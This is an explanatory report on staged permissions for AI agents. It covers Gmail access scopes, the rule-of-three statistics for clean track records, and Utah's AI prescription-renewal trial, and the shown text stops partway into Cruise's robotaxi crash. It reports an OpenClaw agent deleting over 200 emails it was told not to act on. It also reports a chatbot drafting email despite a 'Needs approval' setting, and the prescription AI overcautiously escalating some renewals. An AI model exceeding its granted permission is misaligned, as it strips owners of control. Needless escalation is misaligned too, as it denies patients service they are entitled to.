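# How demonstrated control over AI agents builds trust and widens what they are permitted to do

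## What a permission for an AI agent is, and what evidence can support it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, sending prescriptions or driving a car, rather than only giving answers. Most office agents use a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot. Developers connect the model to tools, which are programs for searching files, changing databases, sending messages or making payments. The model then works through a task by choosing which tool to use at each step. Driverless cars run on other software, but they are also agents because steering and braking are actions.

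Because an AI agent acts, someone has to set its permission, meaning what it may do without a person approving each action. A law, permit, contract, company rule or software setting can do this. Control is people's ability to limit the agent, see what it does, stop it, and undo or correct the result. People have a reason to widen a permission when they have seen control work, and to withdraw it when they have seen control fail. A staged permission widens in steps, each depending on evidence from the one before.

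The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, both of which a permission sets. The action-space covers which tools the agent may use, on which systems, and whether it may change what is there or only read it. Autonomy is how far the agent may choose its own way to the goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often a person steps in. The model's capability determines neither. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from capability, and a company can tightly restrict even a very capable agent.

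### One mailbox, several permissions

Suppose someone connects an agent to a Gmail account. Google divides outside software's access into "scopes", and the account owner agrees to particular ones. A read-only scope lets the software view messages and settings. Another lets it only send mail. A wider one lets it read, write and send mail, but not bypass the trash to delete messages immediately and permanently. The widest also allows that kind of deletion, and Google asks developers to request it only if their application needs it.

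The model can be identical in all four cases, but the worst thing a mistake can do differs. If an agent that can only read summarises a message wrongly, the owner can open the original. If an agent moves the message to the trash, the owner can fetch it back. If it sends a message to the wrong customer, the owner cannot unsend it. IMDA illustrates reversibility with nearly the same example, in which an agent that books a meeting on the wrong day can rebook it, while an email to an outside party is much harder to take back.

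Letting an agent write drafts that its owner then sends would be a natural intermediate permission, but Gmail has no scope that allows only this. The scope that lets software manage drafts also lets it send them, so the owner must rely on the agent's own software to hold each message until a person approves it.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested how five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI handled permissions in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the request marked as needing no approval. The user could turn off this automatic judgement only by revoking access to the tool. In chat mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT asked about every action that a permission covered,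 and users could not approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where it operates a remote browser, users could set no permissions and it opened Gmail freely. An unapproved draft does no harm, and these products change from month to month, but most people would read "Needs approval" as "ask me first", so Claude's actual permission was wider than the label suggested.

In prior review, a person checks the agent's decision before it takes effect, for example by approving a message before it goes out. If the agent sends messages on its own and the owner checks the sent folder later, the review is retrospective, and it may cover every case or a sample. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes this distinction in a five-level scale. At the lowest level, the agent only observes. At the next three, it may recommend, then act once a person has approved,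 then act alone within set bounds. At the highest level, it may also hand part of its authority to other agents.

A company can use both kinds of review at once, as the software firm Dayos does in a case that IMDA describes. Dayos gave an agent its internal IT requests and sorted them by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, such as a failed connection between two systems, the agent works out the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

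Prior review can catch a mistake before it does damage. But each review takes someone's attention, and people who must approve many actions stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. That helps, but a reviewer who never overrules the agent may just have a very good agent. A company would have to insert a few known errors to find out whether the reviewer is paying attention. Retrospective review takes far less labour, but it comes too late to stop irreversible actions.

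### Who decides, and what they can lose

The user decides first, by connecting the mailbox and choosing the settings, and stands to lose messages, money or privacy. In a company, more senior people make the larger decisions. IMDA gives board members and senior executives the job of defining what agents may be used for and which data the agents may reach. If these leaders allow too much, the company pays for the damage and may lose customers or a licence. Allowing too little is a less noticeable mistake, in which the company pays for an agent and then pays staff to approve everything it does. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines the allowed level of autonomy as the amount of accountability that an organisation is willing to assume.

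Auditors and insurers do not usually set the permission, but a board may not dare to grant it without them. An auditor provides assurance by testing a claim about the system or its controls and then stating independently that it holds. The auditor risks their reputation on that statement and may be sued if it is false. An insurer who misjudges the risk pays the claims. Regulators are held responsible for harm to the public, and for lost confidence in every company they have licensed if one of them causes a scandal. They can also make the mistake of keeping a useful service off the market for years, but they are seldom blamed for it.

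That list omits the people affected by what the agent does, such as the stranger who gets the misdirected email, the patient, or the pedestrian. They bear much of the risk and mostly have no say, which is the main reason for having a regulator. It is also why companies and regulators should settle beforehand who is responsible for what. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, complained at an industry congress of "accountability laundering", in which companies blame the algorithm (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The incident that had prompted the discussion at the congress involved a mailbox.

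### Track record, control and candour

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). It deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and ran to the computer it was using. The account rests on her own posts and screenshots, but it includes each of the three kinds of evidence that could support a permission.

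A track record is a count of how an agent's past tasks turned out. Yue had something like one, because her agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. By her own account, reprinted in PC Gamer, this made her overconfident. Ahmed reports that the instruction to check with her first worked in this pilot but failed on her real inbox because that inbox was much larger, and he mentions "compaction effects". Compaction condenses a long session to fit into the model's working memory, and it can drop an instruction given early in the session.

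Evidence of control comes from tests showing that people can limit, stop and reverse the agent. If Yue had tried to stop the agent from her phone during its weeks on the test inbox, she would have learned that her method did not work. Another user told her afterwards that the single word "stop" halts the agent. PC Gamer notes that her screenshots show several variations on it but never the word alone. A stop command that depends on someone in a panic finding the right wording is a poor one. The limit on the agent was also only a sentence in its instructions, whereas a read-only scope would have prevented it from deleting anything even if it had lost every instruction. In its advice on OpenClaw, IMDA prefers limits in the surrounding system to limits in the prompt, which the agent may bypass or "forget". It also tells organisations to attempt forbidden actions before deployment to see whether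 the restrictions hold.

The operator's candour when something fails also matters. Yue publicly explained what had happened within a day or so and called it a "rookie mistake". Such candour makes incident learning possible, which means reporting a failure, finding its cause, correcting it and showing that the correction works. Being candid was fairly easy for her because the emails were her own. A company with customers, investors and a permit to protect has much stronger reasons to disclose selectively.

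A strong showing on one of these does not make up for a weak showing on another. An excellent track record, for example, is evidence of how often an agent fails under the conditions in which the record was collected, but it gives almost no information about how bad the next failure will be or whether anyone could interrupt it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how severe the consequences are when it does fail).

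Good controls leave the opposite gap, because an engineer can show that the stop button works and that every deleted file can be restored without showing whether staff will need the button twice a year or twice an hour. Some actions also finish before a person can stop them. An operator's candour doesn't make a bad agent any better, but outsiders learn about the track record and the controls largely from the operator's own records, so they have to believe the operator before they can use either as evidence. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its permits over an incomplete account of a crash, and an otherwise tolerable record would not have made up for that.

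### How much a clean record proves

The track record is the one kind of evidence that supports a simple calculation. Suppose an agent has handled *n* independent cases without a failure, and let *p* be its true failure rate. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as *p* grows, so we can set an upper bound on *p* at the value where the chance falls to 5%, the usual threshold. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p* when *p* is small, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

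Statisticians call this the rule of three. The statistician Hanley set it out in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume a new technique is safe because it hasn't yet harmed any of their patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use the rule, as regulators require, to put an upper limit on the estimated risk of a side effect that no trial patient has had.

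| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 25,900 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 10 |

The top row, taken from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is too rough for so few cases. Taneja and Weber's company makes software that decides when an agent may stop asking for approval. A common rule of thumb is to allow this after ten clean approvals, but the paper points out that ten are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. Utah's trial of an AI that renews prescriptions uses a threshold of 250 patients, which is much better, but even with no failures among them, the failure rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or one in 83 cases. A single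 failure among the 250 would raise that bound to about 1.9%.

The bound is the highest failure rate that the clean run fails to rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. Someone who initially thought every failure rate equally likely would, after 250 clean cases, put the chance of failure in the next one at 1 in 252, or 0.4%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further decisions. For example, an insurer that treated the upper bound as the expected rate for every client would charge too much and soon have few clients. Winkler and his colleagues prefer to state explicitly what is already known about the system and combine it with the count. This is sound advice where such knowledge exists, but there may be little of it for a new agent.

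A low failure rate per case can also make at least one failure very likely over many cases. At 0.24%, an agent that sends 1,000 messages will get 2.4 of them wrong on average, and the chance of at least one failure is about 91%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would do, which the formula doesn't measure.

How much a record of zero failures shows also depends on how carefully reviewers looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers who meet a report of zero harms to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. The same questions apply to agents. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, 250 apparently clean cases support an upper bound of 2.4% on the failure rate, twice the nominal figure. Sometimes a report gives only a percentage, not a count. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied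 and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' published test results and points out that a reported 0%, with no denominator and no explanation of rounding, does not even establish that there were no failures.

### When the count stops counting

The rule assumes independent cases, an unchanged system and the same kind of task. Agents strain all three assumptions.

Two hundred and fifty replies to the same supplier about the same kind of invoice are closer to one case repeated than to 250 separate cases. If the agent misunderstands something that none of those invoices involved, more replies like these will not reveal it. Dependence among an agent's actions can only raise the number of cases needed, so Taneja and Weber treat the number the formula gives as a minimum.

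A model update breaks the second assumption. The earlier cases came from a different system, so on a strict reading *n* goes back to zero, even if the new model is better by every published measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that improving capability does not automatically improve reliability, so reliability needs its own evaluation. Few companies will want to start over with every release. They can rerun the old cases on the new version and restore prior review for a while, which recovers part of the evidence, though how much is a matter of judgement.

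Yue's inbox illustrates the problem with a new task. Moving from a small mailbox to a large one hardly looked like a change of task, but it made the one instruction that mattered fail. Writing down the agent's operating domain, meaning the places, tasks and conditions in which it is permitted to work, helps people notice when they are using it outside that domain.

Removing the reviewer is a change too, and it is easily overlooked. Cases that passed under prior review give a bound on the failure rate of the agent and the reviewer together. The wider permission removes the reviewer, so the company needs the failure rate of the agent alone. Taneja and Weber concede that they know of no way to get this from a log of approvals. A company can get closer to it by counting errors in the agent's original proposals, before anyone corrected them, and by checking a sample of its completed work once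 it works alone.

Rare failures are therefore hard to rule out. Thirty thousand clean cases is a lot for one kind of task in one company. Even modest targets take more approvals than they appear to if one rejected action resets the count to zero. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a true failure rate of 2% would need 965 approvals, on average, to reach the 149 in a row that their rule requires at that tolerance. For the gravest actions, such as destructive commands and access to passwords, their software never grants unattended permission, on the grounds that "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable". The reasoning is right, though a vendor has an interest in saying so. When a count can't settle whether to grant a permission, the case for it has to rest on limits on the agent and ways to reverse its actions.

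### Driverless cars as evidence

Driverless cars come closer than any office agent to meeting these conditions. Their miles can be counted, and their task is always to carry the passenger to the destination without hitting anything. A regulator can draw the operating domain on a map. Serious failures are hard to miss because a crash generally leaves damage and witnesses. Driverless cars can also be compared with human drivers on crashes per mile, while there is no national record of office errors, such as misdirected emails, to compare an office agent against.

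Driverless cars are also informative about control. No person can approve each turn of the wheel, so a driverless car has to work under a permission in the full sense, and people review its decisions afterwards. The permits, failures and corrections of these cars are largely on the public record, including those of Waymo, which regulators have allowed into one area after another. Most of the history of office agents is in the private logs of the companies that use them.

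The comparison with cars is weaker for a general-purpose agent. Such an agent may sort invoices one day and edit a customer database the next, and there is no common unit, like the mile, for adding the two together. Results from developers' own tests are also hard to add up. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* found that one developer counted a challenge as solved if any of between 5 and 30 attempts succeeded, and warns against using such counts in place of independent trials. An agent's mistakes can also go unnoticed in a spreadsheet for months. And an agent that reads email can receive text that strangers wrote to trick it into misbehaving. Few people on the road try to fool a car, but an attacker who can choose an agent's cases will choose the ones it fails, so a failure rate measured in ordinary work no longer applies.

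So the numbers from driverless cars do not apply to an office agent, but much of the procedure may, including the steps, the limits and the duty to report. Some of the arithmetic also applies if a company or a regulator narrows the agent's work to a single task that, like driving, is repeated many times, with every case recorded.

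## Utah's trial of an AI that renews prescriptions

A patient with high blood pressure may take the same tablet for years, and every few months somebody has to renew the prescription, usually after asking the same few questions. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system authorises such renewals. The state's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describes it as the first state-approved programme in the United States to let an AI take part legally in these decisions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with physicians.

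### Permission by waiver

State and federal laws do not technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so Doctronic needed a waiver. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 partly to arrange such waivers. The Office runs a regulatory sandbox, in which it can relax particular rules for one company, for a limited time and under supervision, while the state collects data. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also agree to each waiver. In this case, that agency was the state's Division of Professional Licensing. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists two earlier agreements, one for a mental-health app that schools can offer to teenagers and one for a tool that helps diagnose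 dental conditions.

The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, all three parties signed it in October 2025. The Division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, which includes practising without a licence, when the AI authorises a renewal. Physicians who only lend their names to these renewals get similar protection. The promise lasts twelve months, applies only while Doctronic keeps to the terms, and does not cover the company's other services.

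The Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so it does not have to wait until a patient is harmed. But it has no power over federal law, which still applies under the agreement. The trial therefore also depends on the Food and Drug Administration, which, according to the Associated Press, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### What the AI may renew

A patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside service, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks that the name matches the patient's and reads the drug and dose from the picture. It then searches Surescripts, a network of prescription records, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. Otherwise it asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines,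 allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI authorises a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pharmacist can see that the renewal comes from an AI. Medical Economics (2026) put the price at $4 per renewal.

The AI may renew prescriptions only for drugs on a list of 192, and it may not start a drug, change a dose or alter a treatment plan. The list includes statins, antidepressants and birth control, as well as melatonin and vitamin E, which Americans can buy without a prescription. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. Patients may renew a drug only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician, in person or by video.

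The AI must hand a case to a physician when the case is clinically complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The automatic handoff has a weakness, because the AI will not hand over a case if it misses the warning sign.

Every month Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also report complaints, any harm it learns of, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. This is a good list, but the company itself supplies all of the information.

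### The three stages

The agreement sets out a staged permission in which physicians check every decision at first and only a small sample at the end.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has made it |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

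In stage two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the agreement requires that "every AI-generated renewal decision will undergo retrospective review". HLTH (2026) and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both report instead that physicians will check 10% of cases, a figure that probably comes from stage three. If a fault affects one patient in 200, a check of 100 decisions would have only a 39% chance of including even one example, while a check of all 1,000 would almost certainly include one.

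Medical Economics reported a stricter stage one, in which physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the agreement has no such rule. Reviewing each class would have been a better design, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs will leave many drugs with one case or none, and a clean record on statins is poor evidence that the AI can safely renew prescriptions for blood thinners.

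The agreement also sets no target figures for its stage-one benchmarks, which include the share of requests that the AI approves and the rate at which physicians agree with it. In April 2026 the state wrote that Doctronic must show consistent safety before stage two can begin, which leaves the Office to decide what counts as consistent. The Office can therefore keep the company in stage one for as long as it has doubts, but outsiders cannot check whether Doctronic has qualified for stage two.

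### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah released results from the trial's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%, which a second physician then reviewed. Fierce Healthcare adds that for 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations justified and 31% overly cautious.

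For 100 requests, rounded to whole patients, the results look like this:

| What the AI did | What the physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither physician agreed | 2 |
| Escalated | The physician agreed | 19 |
| Escalated | The physician found this overly cautious | 9 |

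Working alone, the AI would have sent 72 of these renewals to the pharmacy. Two physicians reviewed them in turn. The first would have wanted to know more about six, and both would have wanted to know more about two. The AI would also have referred nine patients whom it could have served itself. That is the better kind of mistake for a new system, since an unnecessary referral only means a video appointment for the patient. The Office's data sheet calls such overcaution "appropriate and welcome". *Doc in a Box* (2026), from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces part of the data sheet and describes the results as very reasonable.

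The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the second physician reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the 91% but not lower it. A second physician who had also read the 66 approved cases would presumably have questioned some of them. At the first physician's rate of 9%, both physicians would have accepted only about 83% of the AI's recommendations.

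In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, Utah officials reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The published percentages suggest that the disputed cases were less a matter of taste than this implies. If the first physician's doubts had been random, the second should have shared them in roughly 9% of the disputed cases, but the actual share was about a third. The second physician may have known of the first one's doubts and been swayed by them. Otherwise, some of these patients were harder cases, and the AI had not recognised them as such.

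The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and Doctronic needs a high rate of agreement to reach stage two. They knew what the AI had recommended, and even an honest reviewer finds it easier to go along with a recommendation than to reopen a case. Independent physicians who decided each case before learning the AI's answer would have provided much better evidence.

### How much 250 patients can show

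Neither Fierce Healthcare, which calls the sample small, nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind these percentages, although the Office receives a monthly count. The trial was still in stage one in August, so it had probably enrolled fewer than 250 patients by May. Even if 250 patients had made one request each, the AI would have recommended only 180 renewals, of which about five would have satisfied neither physician. With so few cases, the true rate of such renewals could be nearly 6%, twice the reported figure.

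About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page on the trial's progress, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic had rated the risk in the cases where its physicians disagreed with the AI, and rated none higher than "minor-to-moderate". By the rule of three, even 180 renewals without serious harm would leave an upper bound of 3/180, or one in 60, on the rate of serious harm. The real rate is very likely far lower because most of the drugs are fairly safe, but that inference rests on pharmacology rather than the trial's record. The bound also applies to the AI and the physician together, since a physician had seen every renewal before the patient got the tablets.

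Stage two would test the AI working alone. From 1,000 patients with one request each, it would send about 720 renewals to pharmacies. At the rates so far, a physician reviewing them afterwards would question about 65, and a second physician would also object to about 22 of those. A physician who spots a problem the next day can still phone the patient, and for most drugs on the list a day's delay does little harm. If none of the 720 renewals caused serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of such harm would fall to about one in 240, which would be a real improvement but still weak evidence about rare, grave mistakes.

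Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, also objects that agreement between an AI and a reviewer measures whether the AI follows protocol, not whether patients avoid harm over time. Measuring that harm would require following the patients for months and comparing them with others who renewed in the usual way.

Doctronic may also change the system before it collects much more evidence. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of the company, told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which it was overly cautious. Patients would benefit if the tuning were accurate, but it would move cases that a physician always handles into the group that the AI will eventually handle alone. The figures from the first five months would also no longer describe the system in use. The agreement provides for regular updates but does not require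 the count of 250 to restart after an update.

### The medical board objects

Even an independent reviewer could have missed problems under this design, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys had deteriorated since the last blood test and the patient did not know, neither the AI nor the physician would have known. Utah's Medical Licensing Board had raised a closely related concern in the spring.

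In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the trial immediately. It argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without one can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It had good reason to complain, because Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, describes the trial as a chance for the board to learn and promises it the benchmarking results. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, had made a broader objection at the launch, telling Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk.

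The state replied the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Office and the Division refused to suspend the trial. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and prompted many changes, and that the Office could modify or cancel the trial if it missed its safety benchmarks. Eleven board members had signed the letter, and the directors noted in a footnote that such letters may only come out of public meetings. Their main argument was that a physician still reviewed every decision. This was a sound reason not to suspend the trial in April, but it did not answer the board's objection, because stage one is meant to find out whether that review can stop.

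Within about two weeks, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) gave a more thorough answer in a memo of 6 May, which considered whether the AI should have to consult a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, while a full record may also show laboratory results, new diagnoses and a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug. The Office pointed out that many human prescribers lack this record too. Utah's pharmacists may issue emergency refills from dispensing history alone, and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. But the Office conceded that the comparison was incomplete, because pharmacists and emergency doctors can see the patient, and because the trial covers chronic disease, where missing information matters most.

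The Office nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record why any patients decline both. A strict requirement would have excluded many of the people whom the trial might help most. By one estimate in the memo, 22% of Utah's adults have no primary care provider. The memo also cites an estimate that links not taking prescribed medicine to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. These are serious reasons, though the Office had acknowledged in the spring that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits from the trial itself. Another reason was that physicians were reviewing every renewal in advance. That will no longer be true once stage two begins, so the Office ought to revisit the question then.

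In the memo, the Office also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs, in response to concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. It would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, from the list. Before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, recent or planned procedures and certain other medicines, and pass the case to a physician if any answer was yes. Patients on these three drugs would need regular physician visits and current laboratory values on file. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would also need a blood test. These precautions are sensible, but the laboratory requirements are hard to reconcile with the Office's assurance, earlier in the memo, that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring.

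The state's later slides for the board list changes to the trial, including the removal of one drug, a clearer process for certain others and improved requirements for medical records. The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but its members' objections helped narrow what the AI was permitted to do. This resembled learning from an incident, except that it began with experts foreseeing a problem rather than with a patient being injured.

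Zach Boyd, the Office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that the Office had since set up a joint working group with the board. Other doctors were still uneasy, and in a letter of 25 June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and to preserve physician oversight.

### Independent evidence and liability

The agreement does not provide for independent evaluation. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on prescription refills before the launch, and that officials were mostly taking the company's word. Doctronic did have a study by its own scientists of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the AI's diagnosis matched the human clinician's about 80% of the time. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding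 whether to continue an existing drug, so the study did not test the AI on the work it does in the trial.

According to the Office's page on the trial, a third party has since deliberately attacked the system to find its weaknesses and reported possible vulnerabilities. The Office believes that the trial's safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely, and that hard limits keep the AI from dispensing controlled substances whatever a user tries. It has also begun an independent review of the data that Doctronic reports. If the reviewers can see the original cases, their work could strengthen the case for stage two more than assessments of another hundred patients by Doctronic's own staff.

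It is still unsettled who pays if a renewal injures someone. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised the contract for leaving Doctronic's accountability unclear. The waiver preserves a patient's right to sue, but Doctronic asserted in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, so a patient who paid $4 per renewal would have been limited to $200.

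In a May memo, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial, arguing that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. This was the right correction, but it came four months after the launch, and the state could have read the terms of service before signing. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello notes that courts have not yet worked out who is liable, mostly because no one has brought them a case on it. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI.

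### Still in stage one

In August 2026, seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in its first stage. In mid-October, Yesil said the state still planned to reduce human oversight if safety thresholds held. The agreement originally ran for twelve months, to 24 October 2026, and allows one extension of up to a year.

The trial may end before the evidence is complete. If it has stayed in stage one because of a shortage of patients, Doctronic had processed at most about 36 a month by August. At that rate, the 1,000 patients of stage two would take more than two years, and even with a full extension the trial would end in October 2027. The company would need many more users, or a new agreement, to reach the sampling of stage three. If the Office is waiting for its independent review, the delay suggests that the stages are working as intended.

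The state has granted similar permissions to other companies. Legion Health may renew some psychiatric drugs under a Utah Department of Commerce agreement that also begins with a physician reviewing 250 requests. The AI must hand the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that Nolla and August AI also had pilots, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. According to Yesil, the newer pilots include first prescriptions for acne. That permission is wider than Doctronic's, whose AI may only continue what a clinician has already started. The state has also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals.

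Mello had warned of such "scope creep", in which approving one use of AI soon leads to a much larger presence than anyone first envisaged. Separate agreements with separate limits are a reasonable defence against it, and Legion's agreement reuses the design of Doctronic's. But reusing a design doesn't show that it works, and by mid-October the state had not yet reported any renewal that the AI had issued without a physician checking it first.

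## Cruise: permits lost over an incomplete account of a crash

California relied on reports from Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), much as Utah relies on reports from Doctronic. In October 2023, Cruise gave its regulators an incomplete account of a serious crash, and about three weeks later it lost its permission to run driverless taxis. The service has since closed, but the case is still useful because few companies' dealings with a regulator are documented in such detail.

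### Two permits

A driverless taxi service in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads, first in tests with a safety driver, then in tests without one, and finally in commercial service, which it calls deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

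Cruise had charged for some driverless rides since June 2022. In August 2023 the CPUC authorised Cruise and Waymo to operate driverless taxis across San Francisco, according to KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco*. Cruise held this full commercial permission for less than three months. The city had asked the CPUC to set safety requirements before granting it, and the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated a call to reverse what it called an unlimited expansion.

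### The crash

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in downtown San Francisco. When the light turned green, both drove through the intersection. A woman was crossing the street on the far side against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and she tumbled over its hood and roof into the path of the Cruise car.

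The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. It had just begun to brake, slowing from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped within two seconds. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent concluded that a human driver in the Cruise car's position would probably have hit her too.

The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on. Its software was supposed to order an emergency stop after a frontal collision, and to pull over to the edge of the road after a side collision, which it treated as less severe. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and registered a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map the software did not recognise this. The car therefore moved forward about 20 feet, at up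 to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath. The software then detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others and stopped the car, which came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

By Cruise's count, this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, so its record included no earlier case of a person under one of its cars.

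### What Cruise knew by morning

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out who had known what. Its lawyers examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Cruise filed their report with Exponent's analysis.

The first news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan's part, and its executives spent the night trying to correct the story. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, used the company's chat to post data that suggested the car had driven on with the woman underneath. By about 7 a.m. the staff had a full 45-second video from nine cameras and had discussed the dragging in two meetings with 109 attendees in total.

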